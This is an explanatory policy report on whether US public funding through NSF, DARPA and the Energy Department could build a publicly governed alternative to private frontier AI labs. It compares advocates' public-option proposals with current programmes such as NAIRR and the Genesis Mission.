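# Could public funding build a publicly governed alternative to private frontier AI labs?

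## What a publicly governed frontier model would be, and how NSF and DARPA work

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program, reason and do much else, that is among the most capable at a given time. A publicly governed frontier model would be one for which a body answerable to the public decides what to build, how the model behaves and who may use it. None exists as of December 2026. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable models available. People who want a public alternative often point out that governments paid for much of the research these companies built on. In the United States, they usually have two agencies in mind, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university science, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky technology for the military.

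To make such a model, developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, and run small experiments to settle the design. In pretraining, the model then learns patterns from the data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers refine the model, in large part by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model learns to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant at this stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Running the finished model to answer users after release is called inference, and it costs money every time somebody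 asks a question. The computing power used throughout is called "compute".

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Users of a closed model can reach it only through its owner's website or programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. This matters for checking a developer's claims, because outsiders can observe what an open-weight model does, but without the data they cannot reproduce it or find out why it behaves as it does. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper on open source and public AI, adds that weights are of little use to people who lack the chips and engineers to run them, so a free download can still leave most of the public without a service.

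### Paying, owning, governing and using

People may call a model "public" because public money paid for it, a public body owns it, a public body governs it, or the public may use it. Advocates tend to combine several of these meanings. Tan and colleagues ask for public support, public access and public accountability, plus commitments from private firms on openness and safety, and they count universities and nonprofits among the accountable institutions. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir put more weight on ownership in *Policy 101*. The definition of public AI they adopt covers layers of the technology, such as cloud computing, data and models, that the public provides, owns and operates. It also includes utility-style regulation of private companies, so a country with no public model could meet part of it through strict regulation.

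In practice, a project can easily have some of the four without the others. The French public supercomputer Jean Zay supplied the computing for BLOOM, a large language model, but the BigScience project, led by the company Hugging Face, decided what BLOOM would be. Meta paid for its Llama models and owns them, but it lets outsiders download the weights under a licence that it can tighten for later models. California requires private frontier developers to write governance frameworks and report safety incidents, but the state owns no part of their models. A government that took non-voting shares in an AI company would own part of it but have no vote in its decisions. The American public paid for stealth aircraft, which the government owns and commands, but private citizens may not fly them.

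Governance is the hardest of the four to define because it comes in degrees. California's rules cover a company's safety procedures but let the company choose what to build and whom to serve. A grant condition might settle one of these matters and leave the others open. A government that funds a project gets a say only where officials write one into the terms of the award, so how NSF and DARPA work matters here as much as the size of their budgets.

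### How DARPA spends its money

The government set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It is part of the Defense Department, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes its job as bringing about technology that keeps the US military ahead. Congress gave it $4.3 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked for $5.0 billion for 2027.

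DARPA's programmes start with program managers. The agency hires these technical experts from universities, companies, the military or elsewhere in government, typically for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. A manager picks a problem, defines what a solution must achieve, and argues the case to the agency's leaders. If they agree, DARPA publishes a call for proposals. Universities, companies and other laboratories bid, and the manager leads the selection. These outside teams, which DARPA calls "performers", do the research rather than laboratories run by DARPA.

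The contracts normally divide the work into phases, each with milestones, which are measurable results that a team must reach by a certain date. The manager follows the work closely and refines the approach with the teams. At the end of a phase, the manager can keep funding a team, drop it, or move its money to a rival that is doing better. A whole line of work can end this way, and the agency treats that as ordinary. Short terms make it easier to end weak projects, because a manager who will leave in three or four years has little time to waste and no long career at the agency to protect by keeping one alive. DARPA says the short terms create a sense of urgency that few other research settings can match. The agency is describing its own strengths, so the claim deserves some discount, but the incentive is clear.

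Most of DARPA's projects are small. The agency has long had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers, who run about 250 programmes between them. If those numbers still hold, the 2026 budget averages about $17 million a programme. DARPA also funds smaller efforts through prize competitions worth up to $10 million and "seedlings", early projects meant to move an idea, in the agency's words, "from 'disbelief' to 'mere doubt'".

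DARPA also knows roughly who will want the result. Its programmes aim for a proof of concept, after which what DARPA calls "transition partners", often a branch of the armed forces and sometimes a company, take over implementation and commercialization. A military customer gives the programme manager a concrete need to meet and has a procurement budget to continue the work. Because of this handover, DARPA's part usually ends well before anyone has to run the technology day to day.

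### How NSF spends its money

NSF takes the opposite approach, funding ideas that come from outside the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), Congress created it in 1950 to support basic research and education in non-medical science and engineering, and it is a major source of federal money for university research, especially in mathematics, computer science and the social sciences. About 80% of its money goes to colleges and universities, according to Widder's *IMHO* (2026), an essay on the agency's budget.

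A researcher writes a proposal, either in answer to a call from NSF or unprompted. NSF sends it for peer review to other scientists, who judge its intellectual merit and its likely benefit to society. An NSF program officer weighs their advice against the money available and recommends an award or a refusal. Most successful applicants get a grant, commonly for several years. A grant leaves the researcher a great deal of freedom. NSF expects reports and publications, but it does not usually set the kind of phase-by-phase targets that a DARPA contract depends on.

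NSF provides telescopes, ships, supercomputers and other large undertakings through cooperative agreements, under which another institution does the work and NSF staff review its plans and progress. NSF pays for construction, largely from a separate account for major equipment, and a university or a consortium of universities builds the facility and runs it for researchers across the country. The Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a supercomputing project at the University of Texas at Austin, follows this pattern. Researchers apply for time on such machines and keep control of their own projects. A shared computing facility is the nearest thing in NSF's ordinary practice to an AI laboratory with expensive shared hardware, though the people who run it do not choose a single large project to build with it.

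The agency has moved somewhat closer to how DARPA works. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes plans for "Tech Labs", full-time teams with operational autonomy and milestone-based funding. They belong to NSF's technology directorate, whose budget rose from $618 million to $901 million between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, while the six older research directorates lost 16% of theirs, by Widder's calculation. In organization, though not in scale, a team of engineers with shared leadership, a target and a few years of funding is much closer to the staff of a training run than scattered university grants are.

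NSF had $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, down from $9.06 billion the year before. For 2027, the president requested just under $4 billion, excluding $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. Of that request, $655 million is for AI of all kinds, including education and infrastructure. The House subcommittee in charge of NSF's budget proposed $7 billion, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations. Senators proposed a modest increase in a November draft, and Congress has until December 11 to act, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

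Researchers may not get all the money Congress budgets for them. Over the past year NSF held back $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). How NSF chooses projects is also in dispute. In May the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees approval over grants and letting agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed. NSF planned to follow the proposal but then dropped the plan for now, van Deelen reported in November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). The process described above, in which peer reviewers advise and program officers recommend, is how NSF has long worked and still officially works, but it may not be how NSF would award money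 for a public model.

Neither agency normally builds a product for the general public and keeps it running. DARPA hands over its proofs of concept, and NSF pays universities to run instruments for researchers. The partial exceptions are ARPANET and NSFNET, the computer networks that the two agencies sponsored on the way to the internet. A public model would need a single team to carry out the training run and then an inference service with no end date, and it is not obvious which part of the US government would house both. Federal research money has no central source, and individual agencies mostly fund what serves their own missions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains. Neither agency's mission currently includes running a chatbot or coding assistant for the general public.

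### What would count as success

Nobody can test whether public funding could build an alternative without first specifying how close to the frontier the model must come and how long it must stay there.

Lawmakers have tended to define frontier models by the compute used to train them. California's SB 53, the law behind the safety rules mentioned above, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This threshold works tolerably for identifying big developers but is a poor test of ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and a public laboratory could exceed the threshold and still produce a mediocre model. Pretraining loss, which measures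 how well a model compresses text, is a closer measure of ability, but Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which provides much of what makes a model useful.

A better measure is a common scale that combines results from many tests, such as the one maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158, so a gap of a point or two means little. On such a scale, a public model can be called at the frontier if its score on the day of release falls within the uncertainty range of the best model available, near the frontier if it matches what the best model could do at some time in the previous year, and well behind if the lag is longer. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, but leading models improve a lot in a year. Epoch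 AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that an average year of progress among them was about as large as the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The best score has also climbed almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so the same lag in months leaves a public model further behind in ability than it used to.

A model that reaches the frontier on the day of its release will fall behind within months if its makers do nothing more, because the companies will keep improving theirs. One large appropriation might pay for one model, but keeping a public model at the frontier means repeating the whole process, from data to post-training, for every generation while also paying for inference on the model already in use. That takes a permanent institution with a reliable budget. A claim that public money could build an alternative may therefore mean anything from a single model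 a couple of years behind the companies' best to a permanent public competitor at the frontier. In either case, the model is publicly governed only if a body accountable to the public decides what it is, how it behaves and who may use it.

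## The case for a public option in AI

Most people who campaign for a publicly governed model want something at the modest end of that range. They want a "public option", a service that the government offers at a reasonable price alongside private ones. Americans know the phrase from the health care debate, where it meant a government insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. The postal service is similar, since anyone can use it or choose a private courier instead.

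The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders applied the idea to large language models in a 2023 *Foreign Policy* article, *Build AI by the People, for the People*. They asked Congress to fund and direct a federal programme to build models that anyone could reuse. In 2024, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal defended public AI on security grounds in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research centre. The same year, the Public AI Network, an advocacy group, published a white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. Several of its members later worked on the position paper by Tan and colleagues, who want governments to treat AI as infrastructure, like highways or electricity.

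In May 2026 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein joined the advocates of a public option. He wrote in *There's something else we should be worrying about* that policymakers had so far concentrated on preventing harm to the public. Klein had heard a version of the idea five years earlier in an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview, in which Altman said that "this would be a public sector project" if the country worked in a better way. He also said that OpenAI had sought public funding before it adopted a profit-making structure, and had found no interest.

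### The argument step by step

The advocates differ in emphasis but rely on much the same argument:

1. AI companies' interests differ from the public's, so companies will sometimes build and sell AI in ways that hurt the public or leave its needs unmet.
2. Governments can limit that harm through regulation, but regulation alone does not produce the models and services that the public lacks.
3. Free open-weight models from companies do not fill the gap, because a company can stop releasing them whenever it likes.
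4. A public model would fill the gap, and would also set a standard that private models must beat to win customers.

The conclusion that governments should build such a model also depends on two claims that the advocates defend more briefly. The first is that a government can afford a good enough model, and the second is that a public body would look after the public's interests better than a company would. All six claims are at least partly empirical, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

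Leaders of AI companies concede that their incentives can be a problem. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in May that AI companies' incentives and constraints "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Wagman, 2026, *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AI companies themselves the next tier of risk. Karen Kornbluh, who ran the White House's National AI Office, argues in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that the danger is greater because a handful of companies now control so much at once, from the chips and the cloud to the models and applications.

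Schneier and Sanders worry most about personal assistants. They compare using a search engine in the 2010s to being watched by a security camera, and using AI in the late 2020s to having a butler who hears everything, forgets nothing and secretly works for somebody else. Sitaraman and Pascal are more concerned with what companies neglect. Technology firms have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits, because there is little money in it. Sitaraman and Pascal expect firms to neglect AI safety too, because it benefits everyone but earns little for the company that provides it. They also worry about dependence on private companies. Elon Musk has acknowledged withholding his company's Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person or firm should be able to undermine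 US policy.

A company's interests differ from the public's almost by definition, since shareholders expect a return. How often the difference does serious damage is an empirical question, and many of the advocates' examples come from social media, search and satellites rather than from AI models. Companies also have to please their customers, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that private firms have made advanced models available cheaply or for free. They object that users may be giving up their data in return, and have no say in what happens next.

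A regulator can forbid a company to release a dangerous model, but cannot easily make it build a model that works well in Swedish. Tan and colleagues point out that Swedish researchers trained a public model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT handled Scandinavian languages badly. But regulators can get things built if they have enough power over a company. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves give the example of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. It had to meet public service mandates at regulated rates, and its regulated profits supported Bell Labs, one of the most inventive laboratories of the twentieth century. They want rules from the same tradition for AI. Cloud providers and chip makers would have to serve all customers on equal terms and might be barred from developing models as well, much as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried.

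So regulation could do more than the argument suggests, but the company would still design the model. The same is true if the government buys or licenses models from companies. Schneier and Sanders reject that option because it would give the public no control over how the models are trained and no detailed insight into it.

Companies have withdrawn free products. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open-weight Llama models, because the company is turning to closed ones. In April 2026 Alibaba ended free access to Qwen Code, its coding tool. A company cannot delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the main risks are that it will change the licence or keep the next generation closed. Those risks are still serious because models become outdated so quickly.

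A retreat by companies from open releases would matter more because people depend so heavily on their models. Tan and colleagues compare monthly downloads in January 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million, while two models from nonprofits, Pythia and OLMo 3, had 900,000 and 170,000. An exception they note is LAION, a nonprofit that trained on German public supercomputers and whose audio model had 14 million monthly downloads. They infer that volunteers with public machines can match companies. This holds for LAION's models, but those are far smaller than a frontier language model. Several companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, release strong open-weight models, so one company's retreat need not end the supply. Nobody can tell from the record so far whether all of them will retreat.

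The claim that a public model would set a standard for private companies has the least evidence behind it. Schneier writes in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* that a public model would offer "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices". A company whose product was more expensive, worse or less trustworthy would lose customers to the public one. Sitaraman and Pascal describe a similar effect in government purchasing. An agency that can do the job with its own staff and models can turn down a bad bid, which would put pressure on contractors even if ordinary people never used the public model. Both mechanisms depend on the public model being good enough for customers to switch. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, hold up the Swiss public model Apertus as their example, but admit that it does not seriously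 compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance.

None of the advocates assumes that government will reliably protect the public interest. Schneier and Sanders say that the US government is not fully transparent and does not always keep data safe, but they consider the companies a worse risk. Sitaraman and Pascal note that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of any public AI. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, add that a model built with taxpayers' money can still be closed to auditors.

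### What each proposal would build

The proposals share an argument, but their authors would build rather different things with public money.

| Proposal | What the public would build | Who would run it | How capable it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Models only; chips, cloud and most applications stay private | A federal or state agency | A baseline for companies to beat |
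| Sitaraman and Pascal | Data centres, cloud services, data and models | The federal government, with its own technical staff | Frontier for safety research, unspecified for other uses |
| Tan and colleagues (position paper) | Data, pretraining, post-training and inference | Governments, national laboratories, utilities, universities and nonprofits | "Competitive", with lasting access as the priority |
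| Klein | A model, subsidised computing and public data sets | A public body | Frontier |
| *Airbus for AI* | Shared pretraining and a service for using the models | A company formed by several countries | Existing open models first, frontier later |

Only Klein explicitly asks for a frontier model. Schneier and Sanders expect that ethical scrutiny, political constraints and weaker competition might make a public model worse than private ones and slower to improve. They think wider access would be worth these drawbacks, and they cite open-source developers as evidence that private companies are not always the most innovative. They do not propose taking over the companies or driving them out of business, though Schneier has separately published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, a proposal for what to do if those two companies fail.

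Schneier and Sanders keep their plan narrow because they believe that public control matters most in the design of the model. Somebody has to decide whether to train it on copyrighted works, whom to serve when demand exceeds the available computing power, and whether the police or hospitals may use it. Schneier wants a transparent and accountable agency to make these decisions, with public participation. Leaving chips and data centres in private hands keeps the project smaller, but a public laboratory that rented computing from the big technology companies would depend on the firms it was meant to rival. In their 2023 article, Schneier and Sanders raise much the same objection to funding start-ups as rivals to these companies, which they call self-defeating because start-ups rent their computing from them.

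Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own data centres and run its own cloud. They count one dominant designer of AI chips and three big cloud providers, and object that existing federal AI programmes depend on those firms. For instance, a contractor developed and operates the Defense Department's shared platform for building AI, which runs on a private cloud. They also want the government to employ its own engineers. In their view, decades of contracting out have left it with expensive consultants and failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Staff who build AI would also be better at judging what companies offer to sell.

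Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if advanced models may pose catastrophic risks, as the heads of the leading companies have warned, government employees and independent researchers should be able to build and test them. They would prefer public officials to be the first to encounter a dangerous system, because officials would probably be working in a closed, classified facility, would have less reason to rush a release, and belong to a government with long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. A classified laboratory would be publicly governed, through the president and Congress, but the public could not use its models and would know little about them. The argument is a good one for public capacity in safety research, but such a laboratory would do little for the small business or charity that Schneier and Sanders hope will build on a public model.

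Tan and colleagues come from open-source software, and their argument begins with its limits. Under their four principles, public funding would cover data, post-training, deployment and inference as well as pretraining. Public access would let researchers, local communities and others outside the big companies build, adapt and use competitive models. Publicly accountable institutions would host and maintain the models, and governments would encourage or require private companies to make the same commitments, including community control.

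Sitaraman and Pascal pay unusual attention to inference, for good reason. When people use a company's model, they correct it, rephrase their requests and accept or reject its answers. Programmers who use coding agents such as Claude Code also reveal how they plan and debug. The company keeps this valuable training material and can use it to improve its next model and attract more users. Open-weight models don't benefit in the same way because each organisation that hosts one keeps its own records. A public inference service could collect such feedback in one place and share it with everyone who develops public models. That would help those developers catch up, but it would also give a public institution access to many people's conversations, so the privacy rules that Sitaraman and Pascal ask for would be essential.

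The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility already runs a small version of a public option. It gathers donated computing from several countries and lets people use public models, including Apertus, for free. Tan and colleagues also propose that governments use funding to improve auditing. Outside auditors of private models often cannot tell whether they are testing the version that the public uses, and the company can cut off their access. A government could require the developers it funds to give auditors full access and keep a copy of each version.

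Klein's agenda is the broadest. His column also calls for subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, AI that helps people deal with government services, and new public data sets, according to *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a summary on the New Savanna blog for which the blogger used Anthropic's model Claude. He wants the government to guarantee a market for AI that solves public problems, as it did for Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. One of his examples is AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, which developers could train only because public funders had supported the Protein Data Bank, an archive of known structures, since the 1970s. The example shows the value of public data but is weaker support for a public model, since Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, built the best-known system of that kind. A critic replied in the Washington Examiner's *The government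 has no business in AI* that government cannot keep pace with the leading technology companies. This objection is much stronger against a frontier model than against a baseline.

The American proposals say little about money. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders estimated that the computing for one training run would cost more than $100 million, which they thought a government could easily afford, but they gave no total for a programme. Sitaraman and Pascal give no budget either, though they doubt that the $455 million requested for one Energy Department AI initiative would be enough. They answer the charge that public AI would cost too much by pointing to the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet. These are evidence that the government can carry out large projects when it is determined to, but they do not show what public AI would cost. Tan and colleagues do not necessarily ask for new money.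 They want governments to attach better conditions to their existing AI spending, including their purchases from companies.

### Airbus for AI and CERN for AI

Few countries outside the United States and China could pay for a frontier model alone, and many have tried to build smaller ones. European governments and universities trained separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian. Tan and colleagues conclude that dividing the available computing power this way left no project with enough for a frontier model. Tan, Jackson and colleagues add that spending $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a public data centre, is not enough to compete meaningfully with the leading laboratories. They propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK combine their efforts in one "Public AI Company".

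The proposal is modelled on Airbus. In the late 1960s, European aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, helped finance a joint manufacturer and promised to buy its aircraft, and each country specialised in part of the aircraft. For AI, each country would choose a national member, which could be a public laboratory, a private company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a mixture. The joint company would handle pretraining, share chips and experts, and offer customers a single product. The national members would adapt the models to their own languages, run them in local data centres and deal with the public, much as national airlines fly the aircraft Airbus makes.

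Tan, Jackson and colleagues give a cost only for a prototype of their plan. They estimate that ten people could adapt existing open models and test demand in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. They say that a "$2 billion 'leading frontier model'" is the wrong place to start, since good enough open models are already available. They recommend that the company start with four laboratories instead of twenty, avoid permanent national quotas, and have a plan for closing down if it fails. They also predict that a consortium backed by several governments would immediately become a contender at the frontier. The prototype could not support that prediction, because it would show whether people want the product but not whether the members would pay for a frontier training run.

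Each national member could also operate as a public utility. A regulator would let it earn a set return on its chips and data centres, as a water company does on its pipes, and in exchange would require it to offer everyone an affordable service. Models age much faster than pipes, so Tan, Jackson and colleagues suggest letting the utility recover its costs within two or three years. They recognise that this arrangement could weaken the incentive to innovate and would require regulators to forecast how much to invest in a field where forecasting is very hard.

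Tan, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Airbus has limits. Airbus had few customers, many of them national airlines whose purchases governments could guarantee, and its designers took decades over an aircraft. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and release new models every few months. To help their proposed company keep up, they want its managers to decide on commercial grounds, free of political favour. This would probably make the company more competitive, but it would also give the public less say over what it builds. Sanders and Schneier distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", in which a country pays for domestic AI without any guarantee of controlling it. A consortium made up largely of private national champions could easily become sovereign AI in this sense.

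The other common multilateral idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The term covers several proposals, with no single plan or budget, including one from CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. The comparison with CERN suggests a research institution that shares expensive equipment, while the comparison with Airbus suggests a manufacturer with customers. Tan, Jackson and colleagues group the CERN proposals with research consortia such as OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 European institutions are developing open models. They think such bodies create public value and protect national independence but cannot compete at the frontier, because researchers have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital. They still admire CERN's transparent governance, which they credit with keeping member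 governments committed to funding it.

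## The case for shared research infrastructure and partnerships with companies

US policy differs from all of these proposals. Under both President Biden and President Trump, the government has helped researchers get computing, data and scientific models, often with companies as partners, and has left general-purpose frontier models to the private sector. Much of this help comes through three programmes. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by NSF, connects university researchers with computing, data and models. The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, applies AI to science and engineering. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and NSF, is meant to pay universities to study how to understand, control and secure AI systems.

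### Spending on what markets neglect

The best argument for shared infrastructure and partnerships is that public money should go to what markets neglect. Companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on general-purpose models because they expect to sell them. A government that trained another would spend a great deal on something close to what people can already buy. The same money would achieve more where no company expects a profit. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) gives this reason for the agency's own programme, arguing that many of the AI problems that matter most for national security "remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications".

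Much of science is in the same position. A drug company might pay for a model that designs its own drugs, but it has little reason to clean up the data from decades of publicly funded fusion experiments so that everyone, including its rivals, can train on it. Sitaraman and Pascal reason the same way about AI safety and conclude that the government should build models itself. A supporter of current policy can accept their premise but conclude instead that the government should pay for the neglected research and use the companies' models to do it.

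The same argument supports working with companies. Matthew Marge, the DARPA program manager who runs AI Forge, says that companies have the large models and the computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation of scientists. Some research needs both. Using a company's model also saves the government from having to replace its own every few months, which would be the most expensive part of staying at the frontier.

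Shared infrastructure is a sensible remedy if the market is neglecting fusion data or research on controlling AI. But Schneier and Sanders believe the market is neglecting a general assistant that is accountable to the public, and better computing for scientists will not provide one. The argument also assumes that the money goes to neglected work and that companies will keep lending their models on acceptable terms. Those assumptions hold much better for some of the three programmes than for others.

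### NAIRR

Before paying for a national research resource, Congress set up a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, mostly on computing, data and other resources for researchers who could not otherwise get them. NSF would have overseen the work, and an independent organisation would have run it day to day.

President Biden ordered a much smaller pilot later that year, and NSF launched it in January 2024. The pilot is essentially a broker. Government agencies, universities and companies offer time on their machines, cloud credits, models and data sets, and researchers apply for what their projects need. NSF says more than 25 private partners have taken part. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years.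 These figures show that researchers want the service, but not how much computing each team received or what the teams discovered.

*January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress negotiated for fiscal year 2026 included $30 million for the pilot. The task force's plan would have averaged about $430 million a year, so the pilot got roughly 7% of that. This comparison somewhat understates the pilot's resources, because much of what researchers use comes from donors or from other parts of NSF's budget. For example, the new supercomputing facility in Texas will serve NAIRR users but has its own funding.

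In September 2026 NSF took a step towards making the resource permanent by awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. At $7 million a year, the award pays for organisation rather than large numbers of chips. The centre will build a single national portal where researchers can find and request resources. It will also help researchers use those resources and coordinate the organisations that supply them. It will work with regional computing hubs that NSF is funding and take over the parts of the pilot that NSF wants to keep.

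Congress has not yet passed a law to establish NAIRR permanently. Members first introduced a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023, but it got no further than a Senate committee in that Congress. Four senators from both parties reintroduced it in April 2026. The House Science Committee has approved a companion bill, according to its *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass one by the end of December.

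MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the House bill would fund NAIRR from donations by federal agencies and industry, with no new appropriation. This makes the bill easier to pass, but it would leave a permanent institution without a dependable income. Researchers would get whatever companies chose to donate that year, which might be older chips or credits for a service that the donor wanted scientists to adopt. Companies could also stop donating. The task force had wanted public money to pay for most of the resource, which would have let NSF decide what to buy.

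In its present form, NAIRR would not produce a frontier model even if it were well funded. It divides its resources among hundreds of teams' separate projects, whereas training a frontier model takes most of the chips in one place for weeks or months. NAIRR is better suited to work that many small groups can do independently, such as testing existing models, adapting them to a scientific field or looking for flaws in them. It is also open only to researchers, educators and students, so the small businesses and charities that Schneier and Sanders have in mind could not use it.

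### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy is well suited to host a larger effort. It has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and 17 national laboratories, most of them run by universities or companies under contract. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission there with an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). The department aims to double the productivity of American research and engineering within ten years.

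Trump ordered the department to build a platform that joins its supercomputers to secure cloud services and the government's scientific data. Scientists would use it to train scientific foundation models on data such as measurements and simulations, and researchers could then adapt these models to particular problems. Scientists would also build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments, including in automated laboratories. The order gives priority to fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and its aims do not include a general assistant for the public.

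Teams compete for awards to do much of the research. The Department of Energy offers awards of under $1 million, lasting six to nine months, to test whether an idea is promising, and awards of around $5 million over several years for larger projects. By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The staged funding resembles DARPA's phases, but no single program manager can move money between rival teams.

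*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams had to include a private partner to apply. There were more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 awards. Requiring a partner can bring in tools and engineers that a laboratory lacks, but it complicates the argument about neglected research. Public money is supposed to cover problems that no company cares about, and a team working on one may struggle to find a company willing to join.

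#### Whether the money is new

The mission began without an appropriation of its own. The department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025 and another $293 million in funding the following March. Most of this money comes from the department's regular annual budget, including funds for work its Office of Science already supported, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress. Some comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law. The December package included established programmes, such as one that develops software for scientific supercomputing and one that operates a fusion experiment in San Diego.

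Some critics go further and accuse the department of taking money from its other research. They say officials moved funds out of the science offices' budgets, relabelled them as Genesis and invited the same offices' researchers to compete for them. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

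The overall budget gives the critics some support. The president requested $8.38 billion for 2027 for the offices that report to Gil, up 1.4% from $8.26 billion the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. With so small an increase, Genesis can hardly grow much unless other science shrinks or the money comes from outside those offices. Whether that counts as diversion depends partly on how much of the displaced research would have continued under the Genesis name anyway.

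In July 2026 the White House announced a much bigger figure, more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). These include research awards, future funding opportunities, data sets and facilities, according to *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. A data set that an agency already owns may be very useful to scientists, but the agency can't use it to pay for a training run. The $5 billion is therefore a poor guide to what the government could put into a public model.

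Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, welcomed the March funding but worried that the White House was asking Congress to cut NSF by 55% at the same time, he told Tech Policy Press in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. His objection is a serious one for anyone who defends current policy as paying for what markets neglect. Basic research with no product in sight is among the things companies have least reason to fund, and NSF is one of its main supporters.

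#### What the companies have pledged

Companies and other partners take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy set up in February 2026. By July it included all 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, and its members had promised more than $800 million in support (Department of Energy, 2026). In October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD committed $1 billion and $500 million, and OpenAI committed $200 million, Wilkinson reports. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

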